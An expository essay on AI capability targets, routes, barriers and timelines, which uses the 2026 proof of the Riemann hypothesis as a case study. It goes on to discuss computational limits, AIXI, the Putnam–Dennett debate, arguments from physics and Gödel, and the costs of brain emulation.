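# Whether an AI capability can be reached, by which route, and when

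## Three questions: whether, how and when

Arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually concern an ability that no system has yet, such as doing most of the mental work that people do. Any such ability raises three questions: whether an AI system could have it at all, which line of research would get there, and how long that would take. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three. It is especially easy to go from "nothing rules it out" to "it will be here soon". The history of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in mathematics, shows why the second claim does not follow from the first.

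### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves, become rarer as numbers grow. There are 25 below 100, 168 below 1,000 and 1,229 below 10,000, according to *Primes and Zeros*, the Mathematical Association of America's account of a lecture by Brian Conrey. Carl Friedrich Gauss found that the sum 1/ln 2 + 1/ln 3 + 1/ln 4 + ... + 1/ln x is very close to the number of primes up to x. For 10,000 the sum is about 1,246, which is 17 too many.

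In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the size of that error to the zeta function, which starts from the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). The size of the error depends on where the function equals zero. Some zeros, at the negative even numbers, are easy to find and have little effect on the error. Riemann hypothesized that all the others have a real part of exactly ½. If he was right, the error in Gauss's count grows hardly faster than the square root of x, and the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be.

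For the next 167 years mathematicians knew of nothing that ruled out a proof, and they had plenty of encouraging results. G.H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie where Riemann predicted, Conrey proved in 1989 that at least 40% do, and by 2004 a computation had confirmed it for the first ten trillion. But none of this showed that a proof existed. For *Prime Obsession*, Derbyshire (2003) asked every mathematician he interviewed whether the hypothesis was true, and some thought it false, as Alan Turing had. Had they been right, a proof would have been impossible all along, and nobody would have known. Numerical evidence had misled mathematicians before. Gauss's formula overestimated the number of primes everywhere anyone had checked, but J.E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it does not always do so.

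The lack of an obstacle did not help anyone guess the date either. In 1900 David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of his day, expected the Riemann hypothesis to be settled within a few years. In a later public lecture, which Derbyshire retells, Hilbert predicted when three open problems would be solved. He thought that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved in his own lifetime and that Fermat's Last Theorem (that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is more than 2) would be proved in the lifetime of his younger listeners. He said that nobody in the room would live to see a proof about the nature of numbers such as 2 raised to the power √2. The proofs came in the opposite order, with the one about numbers such as 2 to the power √2 in 1934, Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis 83 years after Hilbert's death.

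At a workshop in New York in 2002, Derbyshire heard speaker after speaker present an advance and then admit that they could not see how to get from there to a proof. He therefore guessed that a proof was a long way off, and none appeared in the next 24 years.

This view still seemed sensible at the start of 2026. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey from February, called the problem "so resistant". In March Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, said that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In August the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis, but had found a new related result. Newspapers disagree about what Tao thought in October. In Hindustan Times' *The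 Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, he suggests that people and AI together might find a proof by 2050. In The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, he expects no proof before then. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters were still predicting 2035 one week before the proof.

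On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step, and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem as written in the file, but a person has to check that this theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis. The groups' statement, which appears in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certifies both the wording of the theorem and the proof.

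Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* traces the method partly to a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in a simpler setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov built a function that vanishes many times over at the same points, and he used derivatives to count how many times. The argument fails for whole numbers because, unlike polynomials, they have no derivatives. Alpöge instead used a chain of "theta lifts", transformations that carry one highly symmetric function to another, with each lift serving some of the purpose of a derivative. In the announcement that thezvi reproduces, Alpöge credits Claude with the idea that, for a sum over the primes up to X, the chain should be √X lifts long.

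He also admits that he does not yet understand all of the proof, and neither does anyone else. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "don't know what the proof is". We therefore can't yet tell whether Tao was right in March about the need for new mathematics. James Maynard of Oxford thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof rests on existing techniques.

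### Target, route, barrier, timeline

A *capability target* is something an AI system would be able to do, described without saying how to build the system. The wording of a target matters. As of November 2026, there is an AI system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis with an expert steering it. Proving it unaided is a different target, and Alpöge's result does not show that anyone has reached it, because Hindustan Times reports that Claude was not working autonomously, and Alpöge has published neither his prompts nor his computing budget.

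A *route* is a line of research or engineering meant to reach the target, and there may be several. When Alpöge published, another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had a separate draft proof of more than 900 pages, which he had written without AI and described as far from ready.

A *barrier* is a fact that rules out either a target or one route to it, and it is important to say which. Whole numbers have no derivatives, which ruled out using Stepanov's argument as it stood but did not rule out proving the hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude found a way around this barrier. A single zero in the wrong place would have ruled out the target itself, because the hypothesis would have been false.

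A *timeline* is a forecast of when a capability will arrive. Ideally it is a probability distribution, because a single year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Two forecasters can both see a 50% chance that the capability arrives by 2035, while one sees a 1% chance that it arrives next year and the other sees a 15% chance.

### The technology in late 2026

People argue most about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which here means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Other definitions are stricter, which makes the forecast dates later. In a survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median forecast was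 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines. Success at one hard task does not show that an AI is general. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI could solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Most of the current excitement is about *large language models* (LLMs), such as Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths. Developers first train it on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, adjusting the strengths to reduce its errors. They then usually train it further and give it tools, such as web search or a way to run code, so it can carry out long tasks as well as answer questions.

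*Scaling* means improving a model mainly by adding computing power, data and parameters (the values adjusted during training) to a method that already works. Leading models have hundreds of billions of parameters. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

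*Reinforcement training* teaches by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. It suits work that a program can mark, such as code that must pass a test. People call the combination of a scaled-up LLM, reinforcement training and tools the present route. A critic who says that predicting text will never be enough may therefore be addressing only part of what developers now do.

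### From "possible" to "soon"

The argument at issue is that human-level AI is possible, therefore feasible, and therefore coming soon. "Possible" means that logic and physical law permit it. "Feasible" is stronger and means that people could achieve it with resources and knowledge they could realistically obtain.

Something possible can still be infeasible because it takes too many resources. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Physical law may permit such a project, but nobody could carry it out. The proof turned out to need far fewer resources, but nobody could have worked that out just from knowing that a proof was possible, because it depended on the route, which was not yet known.

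Even where cost is no problem, a feasible capability may not arrive soon, because someone still has to find the route and follow it. In October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of Riemann's conjecture. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the proof uses many ideas that people had toyed with but never managed to put together. If he is right, much of the material had been available for some time, and the date of the proof depended on who tried to assemble it and with what help.

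The opposite inference, that a capability must be far off because nobody knows how to reach it, is no safer. Hilbert was optimistic about the Riemann hypothesis in 1900, and his estimate was off by more than a century. In October 2026, most of the evidence suggested that the hypothesis was still far from being resolved, but that view turned out to be wrong within weeks.

People disagree about all three questions when it comes to human-level AI, and Sarma and colleagues note that experts differ over feasibility as well as timing. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Transformer reports that Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks scaling LLMs will not by itself produce human-level AI. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that creating human-level AI by learning from data would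 take more computing than anyone could ever supply. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no machine could match human intelligence.

| Position on human-level AI | One holder |
|---|---|
| Possible, and the present route suffices | Sam Altman |
| Possible, but it needs a new route | Yann LeCun |
| Possible in principle, but not feasible by learning from data | Iris van Rooij and colleagues |
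| Impossible | Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith |

Claiming that a capability is impossible implies that it will never arrive, but other views on whether and how it can be reached don't settle when. Someone who agrees with LeCun can expect a new route to turn up within a few years, and someone who agrees with Altman about the route can think the remaining engineering will take decades.

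## What "achievable in principle" means

Someone who calls human-level AI achievable in principle may mean anything from "the idea does not contradict itself" to "a laboratory with enough money could build it". Distinguishing the possible from the feasible helps but is too coarse, so the table lists six senses, roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| What "achievable" can mean | What has to be true |
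|---|---|
| Logically consistent | The description contains no contradiction |
| Permitted by physical law | No law of nature rules it out |
| Computable | Some program would do it, given unlimited time and memory |
| Computable with available resources | Some program would do it with the matter and time that the universe offers |
| Buildable | People could learn how to do it and gather the means |
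| Buildable by a given date | They would manage it by, say, 2035 |

The order is only rough, because something can be computable without being physically possible, and vice versa. A well-defined program can need more memory than any universe like ours could hold. Conversely, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that under the wave equation of classical physics, a computable starting state can lead to a later state that is not computable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam cites their result in *The Project of Artificial Intelligence*, one of his Gifford Lectures, as a reason to doubt that every physical system is in effect a computer.

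People who say something is achievable "in principle" usually mean that it is possible, but listeners may well take them to mean that it is feasible. The physicist David Deutsch argues that there is little difference, because people can achieve whatever physical law allows once they have the right knowledge, but that is a claim about the world and needs an argument.

"Possible" also has an everyday use that does not belong in the table. "It's possible that the train is late" means only that the speaker doesn't know whether it is. In this sense, a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis was possible until November 2026, although none could exist. "Nobody has shown that human-level AI is impossible" likewise describes only the current state of research, and it would be true today even if someone found an impossibility proof tomorrow.

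### Some route and this route

"Human-level AI is achievable" means that at least one route leads to it. "Scaling language models will get there" is a claim about one particular route. If scaling works, then human-level AI is achievable, but if scaling fails, another route may still work. To rule out human-level AI, a critic has to show that every route fails, including routes nobody has thought of yet.

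In a 1972 letter, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote that he expected a mathematical proof that the laws of physics could not have formed a human body from randomly scattered particles within geological time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, sees no reason to prefer Gödel's hunch to modern biology. He adds that even proving that natural selection would take impossibly long to produce some ability would not prove the same of every other method.

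### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that would pass an hour-long test despite having no intelligence. Programmers first list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies make sense. The judge then types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that start with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that start with A, B and C, and so on. In Block's view this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

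Block estimates the length of the list. He takes the psychologist George Miller's figure of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for the hour. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. A smaller version of the machine stores a tree with a single reply to each thing the judge might type. Because only the judge's 50 sentences can vary, the tree has about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

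Aaronson puts the most information that any observable process could involve at roughly 10¹²² bits. Even if each reply took only one bit, such a tree would exceed that limit at the judge's ninth remark, since eight remarks need 10¹²⁰ replies and nine need 10¹³⁵.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how many seconds of speech such a machine could handle. He assumes that people talk at 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, which makes 16.7 bits a second. (A 20-word sentence then carries 100 bits, so there are about 10³⁰ possible sentences, the same as Miller's figure.) He imagines a store 6.9 billion light years in radius, with one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. The store holds about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits, or 2⁶¹⁰, which is enough to cover every possible conversation of up to 610 bits,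 or 37 seconds of speech. Making the radius ten times larger would multiply the capacity by a thousand and add 0.6 seconds.

Such a store would also be useless, because a signal would need billions of years to cross it. If the machine has to fetch its replies before the test ends, the limit falls to 27 seconds. It falls further, to 18 seconds, if a region's storage capacity depends on its surface area rather than its volume, as work on quantum gravity suggests. A machine one mile in radius, storing a terabit per cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds in the test.

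The 27-second limit depends on the speed of light and on how densely matter can store information, but not on the size of the universe. On Shieber's assumptions, then, physical law rules out the hour-long machine in a universe of any size.

This doesn't affect Block's argument, which only needs the machine to be logically possible. He was arguing against the theory that intelligence simply is the capacity to give sensible replies, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He states that the machine need not be feasible or even compatible with the laws of nature, though he speculates that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit inside a head. The weakest sense of "in principle" is the right one for his purpose, but his machine is not evidence that anybody could build an AI.

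### An ideal agent that no computer can run

Block's machine is computable but far too big to build. Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, has an exact definition but is not computable.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts with an agent that repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a reward. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. If the agent knew μ, the probability of each observation and reward given its actions, it could calculate the expected total reward for each possible plan and follow the best one.

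In practice an agent doesn't know μ. AIXI replaces it with ξ, a weighted mixture of all the environments that a program could generate. A program l bits long gets a weight of 1/2ˡ, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. A 10-bit program, for example, starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI then discards programs that conflict with what the agent has seen. Hutter offers strong arguments that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent than AIXI.

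The difficulty is that some of those programs run for ever without producing anything, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that no program can produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle on AIXI's choice, however long it runs. This corrected Hutter's 2003 description of AIXI as computable only asymptotically, meaning that a program could get ever closer to it. They also found a slightly weaker agent, which comes within a chosen margin of the best expected reward, and showed that a program's guesses can be sure to settle on that agent's choice.

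Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which outperforms any other agent that has a program of at most l bits and takes at most time t per step. Its own computing time is on the order of t × 2ˡ. For l = 1,000, which is about 125 characters of code, 2ˡ is roughly 10³⁰¹. AIXItl is therefore computable, but no one will ever have the resources to run it.

None of this counts against human-level AI, since people fall well short of AIXI too. AIXI is useful as a definition of the goal. Hutter points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because the driving problem is hard even to define precisely.

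### Why cost matters

Philosophers have tended to ask whether something is computable and leave the running time to engineers. Aaronson thinks that is reasonable when the choice is between 10 seconds and 20, but not when it is between 10 seconds and 10 to the power 10¹⁰ seconds. His field, computational complexity theory, is the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, n. Theorists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. By this definition, a method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is inefficient and one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is efficient, although the first would be much faster in practice. Aaronson responds that such cases rarely come up.

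Mathematical proof shows why the distinction matters. A computer can find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by checking every string up to that length. In that sense, computers could have proved the Riemann hypothesis ever since they were invented, without anyone discovering anything new. But Alpöge's proof is vastly longer than 1,000 bits, and even at that length there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Aaronson notes that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before a computer finished checking them.

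Gödel saw in 1956 that the interesting question was whether a much faster search exists. His question became the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nearly all theorists assume that the answer is no, written P ≠ NP, but nobody had proved it when Aaronson wrote in 2011. Theorists had found three formal barriers that each rule out a large family of proof techniques, though none rules out a proof altogether.

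Aaronson uses this against people who argue that no computer could ever pass Turing's test. Suppose that nobody needs to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits with someone to be convinced that they are conscious. A table of every such conversation, with what a given person would say next in each, would be enormous but finite, so a program could look up its replies there. A program that passes the test therefore exists in the mathematical sense, and anyone who thinks computers can't pass has to base their argument on the resources a program would need. They might conjecture that every such program needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this, and in 2011 he thought there was little hope of proving it, given that theorists could not even prove P ≠ NP.

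*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) objects that a lookup table merely swaps computation for memory, and that such code is irrelevant to the philosophy of mind. That may be right about minds, but Aaronson uses the table only to show that computability is not the obstacle.

The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested that an efficient program for passing the Turing test might exist but take an exponentially long search to find. Imitating a person would then be "computable with available resources" but perhaps not "buildable", because people might never manage to write the program.

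There is a similar gap in the theory of learning. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proved a theorem about a learner who sees random examples and looks for the rule behind them in a known set of |H| candidates. After

m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every candidate which fits them all will also be right about at least 1 − ε of new cases from the same source. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and with ε and δ both at 1%, about 70,000 examples are enough. So the learner needs surprisingly little data. But the theorem takes for granted that the learner can find a candidate that fits, and with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them that may be the expensive part.

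### Putnam and Dennett in 1988

The journal *Daedalus* devoted its Winter 1988 issue to artificial intelligence. In *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, Putnam wondered why the subject deserved an issue. He had proposed in the 1960s that the mind is a kind of Turing machine (an abstract model of a computer), but had since abandoned the idea. He thought people were confusing two questions: whether a digital computer could in principle model the mind, and whether AI researchers would succeed in making one do so.

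He argued that the in-principle question, taken at face value, is nearly empty, because the same argument shows that an automaton, a simple abstract computer, can predict either a brain or a thunderstorm to a given accuracy. The argument applies to any physical system that is finite in space and time and has continuous laws of motion. In such a system, a small enough change in the starting conditions makes only a small change in the outcome. We can therefore round the starting conditions into a finite number of cases and write down an approximate prediction for each, which the automaton can look up.

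In his Gifford lecture, Putnam complained that the argument proves both too much and too little. It proves too much because it covers every finite system, including those that a computer model does nothing to explain. The air around an aircraft flying below the speed of sound, for example, is better understood as a continuous fluid. The argument proves too little because it relies on a finite lifetime and a finite memory, while many who compare the mind to a computer want to describe what the mind could do without those limits.

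Putnam and John Searle also put forward a more radical version, in which an observer can read any computation into any complicated process, even a waterfall, by choosing suitable labels. Aaronson replies by imagining someone who tries to get chess moves out of Niagara Falls. They would have to encode the position in the water at the top and decode a move at the bottom, which would almost certainly amount to solving the chess problem without the waterfall. If we require that the translation take little computation, "this system computes chess moves" becomes a real claim again, because it is true of only some systems.

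Putnam was more interested in what researchers are likely to achieve than in what is possible in principle, and he suspected that some people had a motive for confusing the two. If AI is about to be a great success, anyone who doubts it looks like a reactionary, so the confusion may be of "strategic benefit".

His own doubts came partly from biology. The biologist François Jacob had compared evolution to a tinkerer who tries out spare parts and keeps whatever works. If intelligence arose that way, there may be no Master Program for researchers to find, only "one damned thing after another", and the number of those things could be astronomical.

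The other source of doubt was induction, or learning from experience. As far as Putnam knew, nobody who had ever entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. A naive learner might conclude that an Inuit speaker who walked in would lose the language. Any child knows that this is wrong, but philosophers had not managed to write down the rules we use to reject such conclusions, beyond vague talk about simplicity and background knowledge. Putnam saw two ways to give a machine background knowledge. Researchers could write it all out by hand, which would take generations if it was possible at all, or they could build a device that learned it from people as a child does. He thought only the learning device would deserve to be called artificial intelligence, and he thought nobody had an interesting idea about how a general, "topic-neutral" method of learning would work.

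Daniel Dennett replied in the same issue, in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, that Putnam had left out the most likely case. The mind might be a crystal, explained by a few elegant laws, or chaos, or a gadget full of shortcuts and ad hoc fixes. Engineers could take such a gadget apart and understand it because natural selection had shaped each piece to do a job. He said Putnam had treated the worst possible gadget, one that is ad hoc from top to bottom, as the only alternative to a Master Program.

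Dennett also thought that philosophers were poor judges of what can't be done. Descartes was certain that no machine could reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, but the machines he knew were clockwork, and he couldn't take seriously the idea of a million gears turning millions of times a second. Dennett wrote that AI researchers say "Build it and see" when asked how to tell a real proof of impossibility from a failure of imagination, while philosophers offer more argument.

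Putnam left his text unchanged and added a note denying that he had offered an a priori proof of impossibility, there or anywhere else. He was right, since he wrote in the essay that we "may never get very far" without a Master Program and conceded that the optimists may be correct. He also objected to the word "chaos", since evolution's countless modifications could still form an orderly hierarchy. In the Gifford lecture he added that AI could fail even if the brain is a computer, just as meteorologists can understand the weather without being able to forecast it any better.

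On the main point, though, Dennett had the better argument. Putnam said only that the number of tricks could be astronomical. He gave no reason to think it was, or that researchers would have to copy the tricks one at a time.

### What learning systems did to Putnam's worry

Douglas Lenat's CYC project was already trying the handwritten approach in 1988. It aimed to enter millions of everyday facts into a database, and Dennett reported an estimate that this would take person-centuries of work. Large language models came from the other approach. They pick up background knowledge from what people have written, so nobody has to enter by hand the fact that people keep their languages when they enter a building. The training procedure is the same whatever the text is about.

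That is close to the topic-neutral learning that Putnam could not see anyone explaining. His essay briefly mentions a forerunner of it, "parallel distributed processing", an early form of neural network that was attracting interest as a model of some mental processes.

He may still have been right that intelligence is a heap of tricks, and for all anyone knows, a large language model is exactly that. His mistake was to go from "there are too many tricks to write down" to "we may never get very far". The number of tricks was a barrier to writing them out by hand, but training turned out to be a way around it.

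The linguist Noam Chomsky was even more pessimistic. According to Putnam's lecture, Chomsky thought nobody could simulate even the language of going to a shop for milk without simulating the whole of human intellectual ability. Language models now handle such conversations easily, while still being bad at other things that people find simple.

Some of what Putnam wrote has held up. He guessed that "relatively closed" areas such as theorem proving might be easier for machines, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports that guess. He also repeatedly asked how much of intelligence depends on the rest of human nature, and language models have not settled that question. They learn from text by people who already had whatever abilities evolution gave them, so their success does not show that a topic-neutral method could have learned as much from raw experience.

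## Arguments that human-level AI is possible

The main arguments that human-level AI is possible all start from the fact that a physical object, the human brain, already produces human-level intelligence. One is based on the physics of the brain, another on the prospect of copying its wiring, and another on how it evolved. None depends on how good current AI is, so a person could have accepted all of them in 1950.

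### The argument from physics

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any finite physical system as closely as we like.
3. A close enough simulation of a brain, given the same inputs, would produce the same outputs, including solutions to problems.
4. Therefore some program can do any mental work that a person can do.

The best-known version of premise 2 is in Deutsch's (1985) *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*. He proposed that a universal computer operating "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every physical system that can exist in finite form. "Perfectly" means that no experiment on the outputs could distinguish the computer from the original, even statistically. "By finite means" requires that at each step only a finite part of the machine changes, that the change depends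 only on a finite part, and that it follows a rule that can be written down in full.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing conjectured in 1936 that Turing's machine can compute anything we would naturally call computable. People usually treated this as a claim about mathematics, but Deutsch restated it as a claim about nature. He pointed out that we can do arithmetic only because the laws of physics happen to allow objects that add and multiply.

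In classical physics, Deutsch's principle is false for Turing's machine. A classical system has a continuous range of states, and the machine has too few possible inputs to describe them all exactly, so it can only approximate the system. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer. He argued that, given what was then known about the forces in nature, it could perfectly simulate any real finite system. It can compute only the functions of whole numbers that Turing's machine can, but it does some tasks faster.

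An ordinary computer can imitate the quantum computer, but doing so may take far more resources than exist. Writing out a general quantum state of n two-state particles takes 2ⁿ numbers. With 410 particles, that exceeds the 10¹²² bits that Aaronson gives as the limit for any observable process. The argument therefore shows at most that human-level AI is computable, not that anyone could find the program or run it in practice. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, object that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state that such a simulation needs.

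Deutsch compared his principle to the conservation of energy. No experiment tests it directly, but a theory that contradicted it and survived its own tests would refute it. He later put it more strongly in his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks", quoted in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, writing that universality was a guess until he "proved it" in the 1980s. The proof assumes known physics. The basic postulates of quantum theory would also permit processes that no computer could simulate, so the argument also needs the claim that brains contain no such processes.

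In the Oxford Martin School (2012) version of "Creative Blocks", Deutsch wrote that AGI "must be possible" because of the universality of computation. But he also wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He blamed bad philosophy for this. He agreed with Karl Popper that people create knowledge by guessing and criticising, and he thought researchers who tried to turn experiences and rewards into ideas were working on the wrong problem.

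Yet he thought the answer could not be very complicated, because it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He thought that only one idea might be missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". In a later talk, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge creation and its risks*, he said that AGI was inevitable but very hard, and that there was no sign it was imminent.

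None of these views about timing comes from the physics, and the same principle would hold whether the missing idea came next week or in a thousand years. Deutsch was confident that current methods were hopeless because of Popper's theory of knowledge, which a reader can reject while accepting the principle. His blanket verdict is hard to reconcile with language models, which learn in roughly the way he dismissed and now do much work that once needed people. He could still reply, as he did in the talk, that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

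### Gödel's theorem and the computable brain

The philosopher J.R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people are more sophisticated than any machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed a similar argument. Both relied on a theorem by Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. For any such system F that is strong enough for arithmetic, Gödel constructed a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it does not prove G, so G is true.

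1. Suppose that everything a mathematician can prove is exactly what some formal system F can prove.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own statement G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. Therefore the mathematician can do something that F cannot, and the supposition was false.

The usual reply is that premise 3 is too strong. The mathematician can see only that *if F is consistent*, then G is true, and F can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, she would have to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to describe her entire mathematical ability, and it might be too long and complicated for her to check. People are also poor judges of consistency. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were sound until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

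An old parody of the argument uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. This limits what Lucas can assert, but it doesn't make the rest of us more intelligent than he is.

The reply about consistency defeats Lucas's argument, but AI's recent successes in mathematics do not. Lucas can allow that a machine may prove any particular theorem, including the Riemann hypothesis, because his question is whether one machine could match everything a mathematician can see to be true.

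Even if Penrose were right, human-level AI could still be possible. He thinks the brain is a physical mechanism that uses quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers answers that engineers could then build devices that use the same processes. Deutsch's 1985 paper also allows that physical systems might compute more than a Turing machine can, although nobody had found such a system. Penrose's argument would therefore rule out only one route to human-level AI, programming ordinary computers.

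### The argument from brain emulation

Chalmers offers an argument that is closer to an engineering plan:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a system of parts that interact according to laws, and "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Critics such as John Searle and Ned Block hold that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but for this argument he measures intelligence by behaviour. He takes more seriously the possibility that something non-physical affects the brain, which might make premise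 1 false, but he thinks there is little evidence of such an effect.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He chose this cautious figure when many enthusiasts were talking about decades. He thought human-level AI had a better than even chance of arriving before 2100, but he would be surprised to see it within 30 years (by 2040).

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters such as nuclear war, lack of interest, and deliberate prevention, such as a decision to halt the research. He does not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial. If people never learn how to emulate a brain, for example, premise 2 is false and no defeater is involved. He admits that a shortage of resources could be classified either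 way.

The date depends entirely on premise 2, for which Chalmers gives two reasons. The first is that a computer can simulate the microscopic physics of any machine as closely as we like. This is the argument from physics again, and it supports the claim that we could simulate such a machine, but not that we could do so before long. The second is that science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no apparent limit. This reason is relevant to timing, but it is an extrapolation, which we can check against what neuroscientists have achieved since 2010.

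### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and building a model from the results. It defines emulation more strictly than Chalmers does, as matching the brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes. A simulation only has to match the outputs. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one.

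Mapping has come furthest. Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring diagram of the neurons and the connections between them (synapses) is called a connectome. Researchers published the first one in 1986, for a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 researchers completed the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A male fly's brain has since been mapped together with its nerve cord, which carries signals to and from the body.

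Mammal brains are much harder to map. The largest detailed map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. A mapped human sample of the same size is less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

But the price of mapping neurons is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron cost $16,500 for the original worm and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost more than $7 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now describes a path to one in about five years for $100 million, thanks to better microscopy, coloured protein labels and software that checks the tracing.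 That is about $1.40 a neuron. At that rate, a human brain would cost some $120 billion.

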